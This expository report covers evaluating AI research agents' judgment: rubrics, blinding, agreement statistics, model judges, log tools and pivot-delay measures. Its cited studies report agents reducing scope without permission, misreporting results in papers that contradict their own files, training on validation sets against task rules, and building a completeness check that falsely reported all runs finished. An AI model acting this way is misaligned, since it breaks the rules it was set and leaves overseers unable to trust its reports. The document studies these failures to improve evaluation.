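A rubric lists the questions that raters answer about each decision and defines the possible answers. One way to write it is to start by reading some logs without any categories in mind. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents, one researcher noted wherever an agent departed from the user's request and developed the categories from those notes. The experts working with Fei and colleagues kept reading logs this way until they found no new kinds of failure, and ended up with 45 kinds. This approach catches failures that nobody predicted, but the categories may fit the logs they came from too closely. The review protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) therefore fixes the definitions before anyone draws the sample for scoring.

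A rubric for research judgment can be much shorter. For each experiment in the invented run, raters could answer three questions:

- Was this one of the best available bets on the evidence so far (sound, unsound or cannot tell)?
- Had the agent already seen good evidence against this direction?
- Which entries in the log support these answers?

The last question makes disputes easier to settle, because another expert can check the same entries. Raters don't need to tally what a program can count, such as the GPU-hours used on each direction.

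### Hiding the ending and the model's name

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. A rater who knows that filtering the data brought the loss down to 3.31 will probably think the agent was foolish to run another learning-rate experiment, with a slower decay, at hour 16. If the slower decay had produced a large gain, the same choice might look persistent.

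To limit this bias, the evaluator reveals the log only up to the decision. At hour 16, a rater would see the task, the four results, the remaining compute and the command that started the fifth experiment, but not its result. The rater scores the decision and can't change the score once the next part of the log appears. The evaluator also has to remove the final report and any file names that give away later events. A rater who has seen data filtering work in one run of a task will also expect it to work in the next. Giving each rater only one run per task avoids this but requires more raters.

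Seeing more of a log can change a reader's judgment considerably. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model ranked an agent's actions. Actions moved by an average of 1.95 places when the model was shown each action's immediate result, and by 3.30 when it was shown the whole log. People may respond differently. The change is also not always a bias. In one log, the agent had to heat a mug but put it down too early. The model rated this favourably until it saw the rest of the log, which helped it identify the steps needed to heat the mug.

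An evaluator can collect two scores, one before the rater sees how the log ends and one after. The first score measures the quality of the decision, and the second can reveal a mistake the rater missed at first. Hiding the ending doesn't ensure that raters find the decision that caused a failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, a person with a software background labelled 40 logs without knowing the outcomes. The annotator avoided flagging successful runs, but placed most labels at points where the agent's chance of success had already dropped or was not changing.

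The evaluator should also hide the model's name, since raters may be kinder to a model with a good reputation. Deleting the name may not be enough, because a model's writing style or the format of its scaffold can identify it.

### Judging the action separately from the explanation

Agents often explain their choices well, so a rater can easily end up grading the explanation rather than the choice. Fei and colleagues used a model judge to analyse all 800 runs. According to the judge, in 82.5% of runs the agent identified a serious problem in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged. Their rubric gives credit for finding a flaw only if the agent acted on it.

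In one of these runs, an agent had to infer physical parameters in six sub-problems and was scored on the average. One sub-problem scored −12.1, which pulled the average down to about −2, and the agent correctly identified it as the main problem. After one failed attempt to improve it, the agent spent its remaining effort raising another sub-problem's score from 0.38 to 0.79, which added only 0.07 to the average. Halving the deficit on the worst sub-problem would have added about 1.0. A rater who looked only at the agent's diagnosis would probably have praised its judgment. The agent had also argued that the worst sub-problem had too little data to improve much, so the rater would need to check that argument before calling the choice unsound.

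As a practical safeguard, raters can first score each choice from the commands, results and remaining budget, and only then read the agent's reasoning. Some good choices look pointless without the reasoning. For example, repeating a baseline with a new seed may seem wasteful until the rater learns that the purpose was to measure the noise. Raters should therefore be allowed to revise their scores after reading the reasoning, as long as the evaluator keeps both scores.

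Explanations are also harder to rate consistently than decisions. In *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search* (2026), three raters agreed less about whether an agent's stated thoughts matched its actions than about whether its decisions were justified.

### Training raters and measuring agreement

Before scoring the real sample, raters should practise on other logs and compare their answers. One of Modgil's annotators initially marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, apparently because they thought the task was to label each type of step. Modgil discarded those answers and gave the annotator a clearer brief. The three experts working with Fei and colleagues needed five rounds of labelling and revising the categories to reach good agreement. New raters using the finished rubric would probably agree less, because they did not help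 revise it.

At least two experts should score every decision independently. With only one expert, the evaluator can't tell whether the scores reflect the decisions or that person's taste. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of decisions to which two experts give the same score, but some of that agreement would happen by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two experts judge the same 50 decisions:

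| | Expert B: sound | Expert B: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: sound | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Expert A: unsound | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The two experts agree on 40 of the 50 decisions, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.80. Each calls 70% of the decisions sound. If they answered independently at those rates, both would say "sound" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of decisions and both would say "unsound" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. With only 50 decisions, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.79, so the experts' true agreement could be fairly poor or quite good.

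Kappa can be low even when experts agree on most decisions, if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the experts agree on 44 of the 50 decisions and each calls 90% of them sound. Chance agreement rises to 82%, and kappa falls to 0.33 despite the higher raw agreement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time about whether a reviewer's criticism of a paper was correct, but kappa was only 0.28. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.82. An evaluator should therefore report the full table of answers. In the example with 44 agreements, the table would show that both experts call only two decisions unsound, out of eight that at least one of them does, which is a problem if the aim is to find bad decisions.

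### Settling disputes

When two experts disagree, the evaluator can have them discuss the decision or ask a third expert. Discussion quickly fixes simple misreadings of the log, but it can also lead one person to give in. In TASTE, discussion helped only when a researcher ended up strongly confident. For *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, three annotators labelled every log independently, and disagreements went to a further review. This preserves the original opinions but takes more annotator time.

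The evaluator should keep the scores the experts gave before their discussion and calculate kappa from them. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports the agreement between two human raters separately from each rater's agreement with the settled answer. Agreement with the settled answer tends to be higher because each rater's own score helped to determine it. If the experts still disagree after checking the same entries, marking the decision as disputed is more accurate than forcing a verdict.

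### Grading by the authors of unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues took their two research questions from NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. The first was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through changes to its weights. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become unreliable because its new data differ from its reference data. They call this design a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as a paper's authors without seeing the paper.

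The researchers behind the two submissions, four of whom were also coauthors of the study, wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped to set the budgets. They later graded the agents' papers on a conference review form, while Kirgis and colleagues analysed the full logs. The graders had spent months on the same questions, so few people could judge the papers better, but they were not blind reviewers.

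Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve coauthors to predict the results before sharing any of them. This makes it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the results were obvious.

| Event | Coauthors' prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Authors rate a paper a weak accept or better | Median probability 30% | They rejected both papers |
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes, including small, hand-picked datasets |
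| The agent gets stuck in a loop of errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | It resolved all but one, a scaffold bug |
| The agent reports results selectively | 7 of 11 expected it | The log review found no evidence of this |

The coauthors were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. They gave a median probability of 60% that the agents would produce a novel, defensible answer or impress the reviewers without finishing an acceptable paper. The agents produced minor findings that interested the authors but did not answer the questions.

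#### Five recurring failures

The logs showed that the agents had a poor sense of what counts as publishable research. The authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small datasets and dropped them after weak negative results. They started with their most ambitious idea each time, so dropping it left them with less interesting ones.

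The agents responded to criticism uncreatively, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Its reviews listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

The third failure, described earlier, was that neither agent started over when its approach failed. The agents also managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. They also stopped following some of their instructions during the run, and both final papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

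Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, and saw most of the same failures. But Sol had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

The experts could agree on what the agents did but disagree on why. Some coauthors blamed a lack of creativity, while others saw poor reasoning or an inability to let go of an early belief. The core team also disclosed that some of its members were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, which could have affected how they read the logs.

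### Conditions set by national laboratory scientists

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Welleck and colleagues, instead has experts set the grading standard before they see any submission, so the results cannot influence it. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers, giving 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also set the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet. Claude Opus 5 drafted detailed rubrics from the scientists' answers, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task descriptions.

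A submission has to be honest, include all the required files, and meet the scientist's conditions for success. It fails any of these three parts if it misses a single item in that part. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems without a time limit, and a model judge graded the results. None of the 135 submissions passed all three parts, and the 21 that passed the honesty part came from only three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4).

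The all-or-nothing rule makes the agents look worse than they were. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. Astra satisfied 84% of the items about the research itself and the required files. When Welleck and colleagues required 90% of the conditions for success instead of all of them, Astra passed 4 of the 15 problems. But there were also serious scientific shortcomings, as 83 submissions missed targets the scientists had specified.

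The agents received a research direction, but in about half of the problems they still had to decide which experiment would answer the question. To see how they made such decisions, Welleck and colleagues read a random sample of 64 logs. In 58 of them, the agent accepted weak evidence that its work was correct or complete. In 34, it noticed that it had not met a requirement but only recorded the failure or settled for a worse solution instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission. Reducing scope can sometimes be a good research choice, but these agents had been told what the scientist needed.

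### What the finished paper leaves out

A finished paper shows what the agent claims to have done, but a reviewer may have no way to see what it actually did. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, the agent reported that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by a factor of 8.2. The agent's code gave only the simple model recent values of the quantity being predicted. This made the comparison unfair, and a reader could discover this only from the code.

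The log also shows when evidence became available and what the agent did next. In Welleck's study, the agent Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernel (a kind of mathematical function) at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It built its completeness check from the same schedule, so the check reported that all 41 runs were finished when four planned runs were missing. Someone reading only the paper might notice the missing results but not that the agent had kept trusting a check that could not detect them.

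Reading the log can also clear an agent of suspicion. One author in Kirgis and colleagues' study suspected that the results came from choices made after the fact. The logs showed that the agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The agents' assistants misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time.

Experts still need to read the paper to judge whether a result is new, important and clearly explained. An agent could make sensible decisions throughout a run and still end up with an unimportant result.

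### Where reviewers disagree most

Experts agree most when they can check an answer against a file or a written condition. Welleck and colleagues compared their model judge with scientists who read three anonymised follow-ups to each of their own original papers. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether the follow-ups met their goals. Agreement fell to 80% for major weaknesses and 69% for scientific quality and impact, counting only the points the rubrics covered.

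People also disagree more about importance than about correctness. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists agreed only 59.9% of the time about how significant a criticism was. Agreement about correctness was higher partly because the scale for correctness had two levels, while the one for significance had three. Reviewers also disagree about whole papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

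Experts are least reliable at judging when an agent should have changed course. In Modgil's study, kappa for the three pairs of annotators was 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18, so one pair agreed less often than they would have by chance. These figures come from a single coding run and are weak evidence about research in general. But Fei and colleagues also found judgments about an agent's reasoning less reliable than those tied to files, and they treat their figures for failures to adapt with more caution.

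Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of any one rater's opinion. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), three annotators rated how closely agents had reconstructed human research decisions. The reliability of their average rating was 0.72, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. A standard formula implies a reliability of about 0.46 for a single annotator.

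### Hours and cost per run

None of the studies of research agents reports how many hours experts spent on each log, so any estimate has to combine figures from different kinds of work. The estimates below assume that experts are paid $119 an hour, the rate included in TasteVal's expert figure.

| What one expert reviews | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A short log from an industrial workflow | 8–12 minutes | $16–24 |
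| Ten research decisions at ten minutes each | 1 hour 40 minutes | About $200 |
| A week-long project and its paper | Two working days or more | At least $1,900 |

The time for the short log comes from *Beyond Final Answers* (2026). The ten minutes per decision is what TASTE's researchers spent on each proposal, including discussion. That is probably too little time for a log, because the rater also has to understand the experiments. The last row is an interpretation of Kirgis and colleagues' statement that experts spend "days on the review" when grading. It leaves out the log analysis, to which nine people contributed.

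Having two experts review the ten decisions in the invented run would take at least 3 hours 20 minutes and cost about $400, more than the $282 that an average Claude Opus 5.5 run cost in TasteVal. Reviewing all 48 of that model's runs this way would take about 160 hours and cost about $19,000.

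## Having language models read the logs

At these prices, few evaluators can afford to have people read every log. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's choices or logs, can read thousands of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used model reviewers to look for cheating in its evaluations because it had too many logs to read by hand. But model judges miss many errors and approve most of the bad research plans they read, so evaluators have to test a judge before relying on it.

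### Setting up a judge

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to read some logs themselves first, including long and short runs, successes and failures, and runs that hit a limit. In its example, agents did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity puzzles, and in some of the failed runs the agent had refused to continue. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refused in many ways. Keyword search works for fixed messages such as "command not found", but it would work poorly for research judgment, since an agent can abandon a research direction without saying so.

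Like a human rater, the judge should see the log only up to the decision it is judging. Using a fresh copy for each decision keeps the judge from knowing what happened later. The judge answers the same fixed questions as the experts and cites the log entries that support each answer. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, a component of the log-reading tool Inspect Scout, numbers the messages so that the judge can cite them. If the judge calls the fifth experiment in the invented run unsound, it should cite the four losses and the 0.01 spread between repeated runs. A program can check that these entries exist, but a person still has to check that they support the verdict.

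Splitting the log is necessary when it is too long for the judge to read at once, and it can also help the judge notice errors. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Time to REFLECT* on agents that search for information and write reports. Each test pair was an agent's log and a copy with one planted error. A judge was right only if it gave the original a higher score. The table shows how often three of the judges were right about errors in the agents' reasoning.

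| | Whole log, no rubric | Whole log, rubric | One step, no rubric | One step, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 0% | 34.3% | 21.4% |

Reading the log one step at a time helped all three judges. The rubric made little difference to the two stronger judges once the log was split, and it made Qwen3-32B worse. Rubrics were more useful for final reports, where they raised Gemini's accuracy on short passages from 23.2% to 56.9%.

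The one-step condition is easier than real use because it shows the judge the altered step directly. In practice the judge has to assess every step, so false alarms accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound decisions, then among runs with ten sound decisions, it will flag at least one of them in 40% of runs. Some failures, such as drifting off topic, are easier to see in the whole log. Staying too long with one direction is probably another, because each experiment can look reasonable by itself. An evaluator can therefore have the judge assess each decision separately and then read a summary of the whole run.

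Using several judges reduces some errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Voting helps much less when the judges share a bias. Dubois and colleagues also suggest using several judges to find the hard cases that people should read.

### Current log-reading tools

Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, lets a user explore a collection of logs with help from a language model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used it on 2,184 logs, with GPT-5 as the judge. The evaluators began with simple questions, such as whether the agent had checked its work, and refined them until most were decision trees. They then compared how often agents succeeded with and without each behaviour.

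*Inspect Scout*, an open-source tool that Meridian Labs built with help from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets an evaluator write a scanner and run it over thousands of logs. A scanner is either a text search or a question for a model. The tool can also split long logs, handle runs with several agents, and compare a scanner's results with human labels. *Transect* (2026) builds on Inspect Scout and puts the labels from several scanners on one timeline, along with token use and links to the original log. For the invented run, the timeline could show six schedule experiments in a row.

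METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) analysed 5,305 logs from seven staff members who used Claude Code in January 2026. GPT-4o first condensed the logs by summarising the agent's actions and keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. They were mostly too high, partly because GPT-5 tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining.

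This method suits METR's question but would be a poor way to measure research judgment. The summaries describe the agent's actions only at a high level, and METR told the judge to leave out abandoned work. Someone studying an agent's choices needs to know what it abandoned and what evidence it had at the time.

### Testing the judge

The most direct way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with expert labels on a sample of logs. UK AISI notes that one person can label objective questions, such as whether code is valid, while subjective ones may need several people. The evaluator should set aside some labelled cases for testing while writing the rubric, because the judge will look better on cases used to write it. The sample also has to be large enough to reveal the judge's errors. TasteVal's experiment monitor matched the human labels in all 30 test cases, but a judge with a 9% error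 rate would also match all 30 about 6% of the time.

A control set contains cases built so that the right verdict is known. For *Time to REFLECT*, a language model inserted one error at a chosen point in each log or report and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked that the error was there, that the original did not contain it, and that the edit had introduced no other major error. They agreed with a kappa of 0.86. The final set had 472 pairs.

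None of the 14 judges did well. The best scores were 45.7% for reasoning errors, 54.5% for errors in using tools and 47.5% for errors in reports. A judge that gave both versions the same score, such as 4 out of 5, was marked wrong, so these results are not directly comparable with coin-flipping. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the strongest tested, but an evaluator would have to run a control set to find out.

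An evaluator could test whether a judge of research decisions uses the evidence by changing only the earlier results in a log and keeping the agent's decision and explanation the same. In one copy of the invented run, the schedule experiments bring no gain beyond the noise. In another, each of them lowers the loss by 0.05. The fifth schedule experiment is a poor choice in the first copy and a reasonable one in the second, so the judge should give them different verdicts.

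The same approach can test for a preference for longer answers. The evaluator pads an agent's explanation without adding information and checks whether its score rises.

The evaluator can test whether judges favour their own provider's models by having judges from two providers score the same runs.

| | Runs by provider X's model | Runs by provider Y's model | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from X | 70 | 60 | 10 |
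| Judge from Y | 62 | 64 | −2 |

X's lead is 12 points larger with its own judge, so at least one judge is probably biased. Experts can help determine which by scoring a sample of the runs without knowing what model produced them. Anthropic has also checked for judge bias in its own work.

### The lean towards approval

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a flawed research plan before anyone has run it. The plans come from 1,099 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. Conference reviewers had rated 641 of the papers as sound and 458 as unsound. Twelve models then judged the plans, first under ordinary instructions and then under instructions to reject any plan that was not clearly strong.

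| | Unsound plans approved | Sound plans approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 points |
| Strict instructions | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 points |

The strict instructions made the models reject more of both the sound and the unsound plans, but on average the models became no better at telling the two apart. With ordinary instructions, about 37% of the plans that an average model approved would be unsound, compared with 42% of all the plans, so its approval is only weak evidence that a plan is sound.

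The wording also affected models differently. With strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every plan, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved considerably, approving 28% of the unsound plans and 66% of the sound ones. An evaluator who changes the judge therefore has to retest the instructions.

The conference reviewers had seen the results, which might have influenced their ratings. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, so the study does not show how well a person would do on the same test.

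Another experiment shows that a control set containing only glaring errors can make a judge look much more accurate than it is. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and planted severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiments. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But the same model approved 35% of the plans that were unsound to begin with, whose flaws were often subtler.

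### Reading the paper and reading the files

A judge that reads only an agent's final paper has even less evidence. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5) write a total of 117 computer science papers in a setup called ResearchArena. An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's an average score of 5.45 out of 10, close to its estimated average of 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025.

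This reviewer was poor at separating good papers from bad ones. On 200 human-written papers, it scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher on average than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. The human gap is larger partly because the conference used those scores in its decisions, but the automated reviewer would also have accepted 52% of the rejected papers.

Zhang and colleagues then had all three agents review every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results. The average score fell by 0.85 for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. The two kinds of review also used different systems and instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop.

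Finally, two of the researchers examined each paper and its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts its own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Too few experiments to support its claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

None of the 117 papers was judged to meet the standard of a leading conference. Even the reviewers with access to the files were too generous. For example, they credited papers for reporting negative results honestly, which human reviewers would not count as a strength.

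### Novelty labels and a rule-breaking audit

Jaffe and Sherburn used model judges for two questions about TasteVal runs. The first was whether the models had proposed anything new. Claude Fable 5.0 labelled 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and could search the web and take up to 100 turns for each one. They drew each model's 30 evenly from its worst, middle and best runs. The judge had four labels:

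- Tuned: the submission follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- Composed: it combines published components in a way that does not appear in the literature.
- Modified: it changes the structure of at least one published component.
- Invented: at least one structural component does not exist in the literature.

The judge labelled none of the 540 submissions as invented, nor any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, including failed ones. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from the more efficient runs were composed. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge labelled 20% of the human experts' submissions as tuned, 72% as composed, 8% as modified and none as invented.

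Jaffe and Sherburn do not report a human check of these labels. The judge found no new components in 540 submissions. Possibly nobody invents one with 40 hours on one GPU, but a judge that never uses the fourth label would produce the same result. If the judge were always right, this result would suggest that inventions make up less than about 0.6% of such submissions. If it recognised only one invention in five, the limit would be about 2.8%. Testing the judge on a few submissions known to contain a new component would show whether it can recognise one.

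The second question was whether a model had broken the task's rules to get its score. After each run, a new copy of Claude Opus 5.5 read the task, the logs and all the submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn checked every submission it flagged and discarded those that broke the rules. If they discarded the official submission, the unflagged submission with the best validation score replaced it. The most common violation was training on the validation set, which accounted for 33% of the invalid submissions.

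The auditor flagged no official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, but the audit found rule-breaking in 10% of Kimi K2.5's runs and 8% of GPT-5.4's. The manual check protects models against false accusations, but it cannot find violations that the auditor missed. To find those, someone would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

### Costs, and questions a judge can answer

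TasteVal's Liaison gives a rough idea of what a model judge would cost. It reads up to 200,000 tokens of the Coder's log to answer one question, for $0.22 on average. At that price, asking one question about each of ten decisions in all 48 runs of a model would cost about $106. Judging a decision takes more reasoning than reporting progress, and if it costs ten times as much, the total would be $1,060. Having two experts check 50 of the decisions, at ten minutes each, would add about $2,000. The combined cost, most of it for the expert check, would be roughly $3,000, which is less than a sixth of the $19,000 for a full review by two experts.

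Another way to save money is to have experts read only what the judge flags, but this works badly if the judge is weak. With the strict instructions in SoundnessBench, an average judge would send 71% of the plans to the experts and still miss a fifth of the unsound ones.

A model judge is good enough when the answer is in the files and a person can quickly check the entry it cites. It can establish whether a reported number matches the log, or whether an agent trained on forbidden data or repeated a baseline with a new seed. In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, the judge also agreed with the scientists more on whether the work met its goals than on its quality and impact.

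An expert still has to decide whether an experiment was the best choice at the time or whether an idea is new, but the language-model judge can do the searching. At hour 16, for example, it could list the four losses, the noise and the untried options, and the expert could then decide whether a slower decay was worth another four GPU-hours.

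## Measuring when an agent changes course and how it spends its budget

An evaluator can learn a good deal about an agent's judgment without grading individual decisions. A program can add up the GPU-hours spent on each direction, count how often the agent repeated a result, and measure how long it stayed with a failing idea. These process measures take little computation, even for thousands of runs, once someone has turned each log into a table of experiments.

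### Turning a log into a table

Each row of the table is one experiment. The row for the fifth experiment in the invented run looks like this.

| Column | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | GPU-hours 16 to 20 | Program |
| Cost | 4 GPU-hours | Program |
| Result | Validation loss 3.49 | Program |
| What the agent tried | Slower learning-rate decay | Program, if the agent described it; otherwise a labeller |
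| Repeat of an earlier experiment | No | Program, if the log records settings and seeds; otherwise a labeller |
| Direction | Learning-rate schedule | Human or model labeller |

Much of this table already exists in TasteVal, because every experiment has an ID, a GPU-hour count, a final status (completed, failed, cancelled or out of resources) and, if it produced a submission, a score. Agents that write their own code leave messier logs. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares such logs with the public histories of people on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. It merges neighbouring versions with identical code, which reduced one run of the Codex agent from 1,290 scored versions to 16.

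Labelling takes more judgment. Yan and colleagues had 151,088 versions, too many to label by hand, so they trained two small models on labels from GPT-5.4-mini. They manually checked 100 labels describing the purpose of an edit and agreed with 81.

The evaluator also has to decide how broadly to define a direction before labelling anything. The agent in the invented run changed direction once after its baseline if the whole learning-rate schedule counts as one direction, but six times if warm-up, decay, peak and their combination count separately, which makes it look restless.

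### Seven measures

The last column applies each measure to the invented run.

| Measure | Formula | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot delay | GPU-hours spent on a direction after the evidence against it was sufficient | 12 |
| Premature pivots | Directions dropped before the evidence against them was sufficient ÷ all directions dropped | 0 of 1 |
| Budget share | GPU-hours spent on a direction ÷ total GPU-hours | Baseline 10%, schedule 60%, data 30% |
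| Time to first baseline | GPU-hours used when the first valid score arrives | 4 |
| Late improvement | Runs whose best score improves in the last quarter of the budget ÷ all runs | 1 of 1 |
| Reseeding rate | Results repeated with a new seed ÷ all results | 0 of 10 |
| Diversity of ideas | Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each direction's share of the experiments | 0.92 bits |

Entropy is zero when every experiment belongs to the same direction and rises as the experiments spread evenly over more directions. After the baseline, the invented run has six experiments on the schedule and three on the data, which gives 0.92 bits. An even split between two directions would give 1 bit.

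The pivot delay covers experiments 5 to 7. By hour 16, three schedule experiments had produced no gain larger than the noise, but the agent kept working on the schedule until hour 28, so the delay is 28 − 16 = 12 GPU-hours, or 30% of the budget. Without the delay, the agent would have reached its final loss of 3.31 at hour 28 and had time for three more experiments. If an agent never leaves a dead end, the delay runs to the end of the budget. If it leaves and later returns, the evaluator adds any hours it spends there after returning.

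### Deciding when the evidence was sufficient

The subtraction is easy once the evaluator has identified hour 16 as the moment when the agent had enough evidence to stop. An evaluator can identify this moment by using a statistical rule, relying on expert judgment, or building the dead end into the problem.

#### A stopping rule

A statistical rule can treat the evidence for changing course as sufficient when *k* experiments in a row fail to beat the best earlier score by more than a margin *m*. Suppose *m* is 0.01, the typical difference between two runs of the same recipe. Experiments 2, 3 and 4 score 3.49, 3.50 and 3.49 against a baseline of 3.50, so none beats it by more than 0.01. With *k* = 3, the evidence is sufficient at hour 16 and the pivot delay is 12 hours. The delay is 16 hours with *k* = 2 and 4 hours with *k* = 5. The evaluator should therefore choose *k* before reading the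 logs and check whether the ranking of agents stays the same with other reasonable values.

The margin for crediting an improvement should be based on measured noise. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that runs a fixed baseline with several seeds before it credits any improvement, then reruns the best few configurations with fresh seeds. Noise can be large compared with the gains researchers look for. In the coding experiments of *SERA* (2026), the typical standard deviation between seeds was 1.2%, and the researchers advise scepticism about improvements below 2–3% even with three seeds.

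A rule of this kind is also poor at recognising good directions that start slowly. In the three-direction problem used earlier to explain regret, the first two experiments in the training-data direction each lower the loss by 0.01, and the third lowers it by another 0.06. With *k* = 2, the rule would reject the best direction just before the 0.06 improvement.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar rule in *FML-bench*. The agent kept modifying its best solution until the validation score had stopped improving for a set number of steps, then explored several branches at once. Over 18 machine-learning tasks, its average improvement was 0.208, where 1 is the full range of the task's metric, compared with 0.193 for the best of six other agents. The difference is small, but it suggests that a stalled score is a usable signal to change course.

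#### Experts and planted traps

Experts can consider what a stopping rule ignores, such as whether the next idea in a direction is better than the last. The evaluator reveals the log one experiment at a time and asks each expert whether they would run another experiment in the same direction. An expert's first "no" marks when that expert would have changed direction. If three experts mark hours 12, 16 and 24 of the invented run, the agent's delays are 16, 12 and 4 hours. The evaluator should report this range along with the median. The range is likely to be wide, since Modgil's annotators barely agreed on when somebody should have stepped in.

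When evaluators plant a dead end, they know which direction fails but still have to work out when the agent could have known. They can find that moment with a strategy like Lorup's oracle, which tracks every hypothesis that fits the results so far and so shows when the evidence rules the direction out. This gives the most exact measure of pivot delay, but only for artificial problems.

When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would cancel an experiment. An evaluator could measure how long the agent continued an experiment after its own condition for cancelling was met. An agent could score well by setting lax conditions, so the evaluator would also have to check that the conditions were sensible.

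### Late and premature pivots

An evaluator who counts only late pivots will give the best score to an agent that gives up on everything. Suppose three agents each face ten dead ends and ten good directions, and can run up to six four-hour experiments on each of the twenty. Three experiments give enough evidence to abandon a dead end. Most of the good directions show a gain by the third experiment, but one shows nothing until the fifth.

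| Agent | Average pivot delay on dead ends | Good directions abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Drops every direction after one experiment | 0 hours | 10 of 10 |
| Never drops a direction | 12 hours | 0 of 10 |
| Drops a direction after four experiments without a gain | 4 hours | 1 of 10 |

The agent with a perfect pivot delay found nothing. Except on problems built for the evaluation, the evaluator doesn't know which of the abandoned directions were good. The best available substitute is the share of directions the agent dropped before there was enough evidence against them, under the same rule that defines a late pivot.

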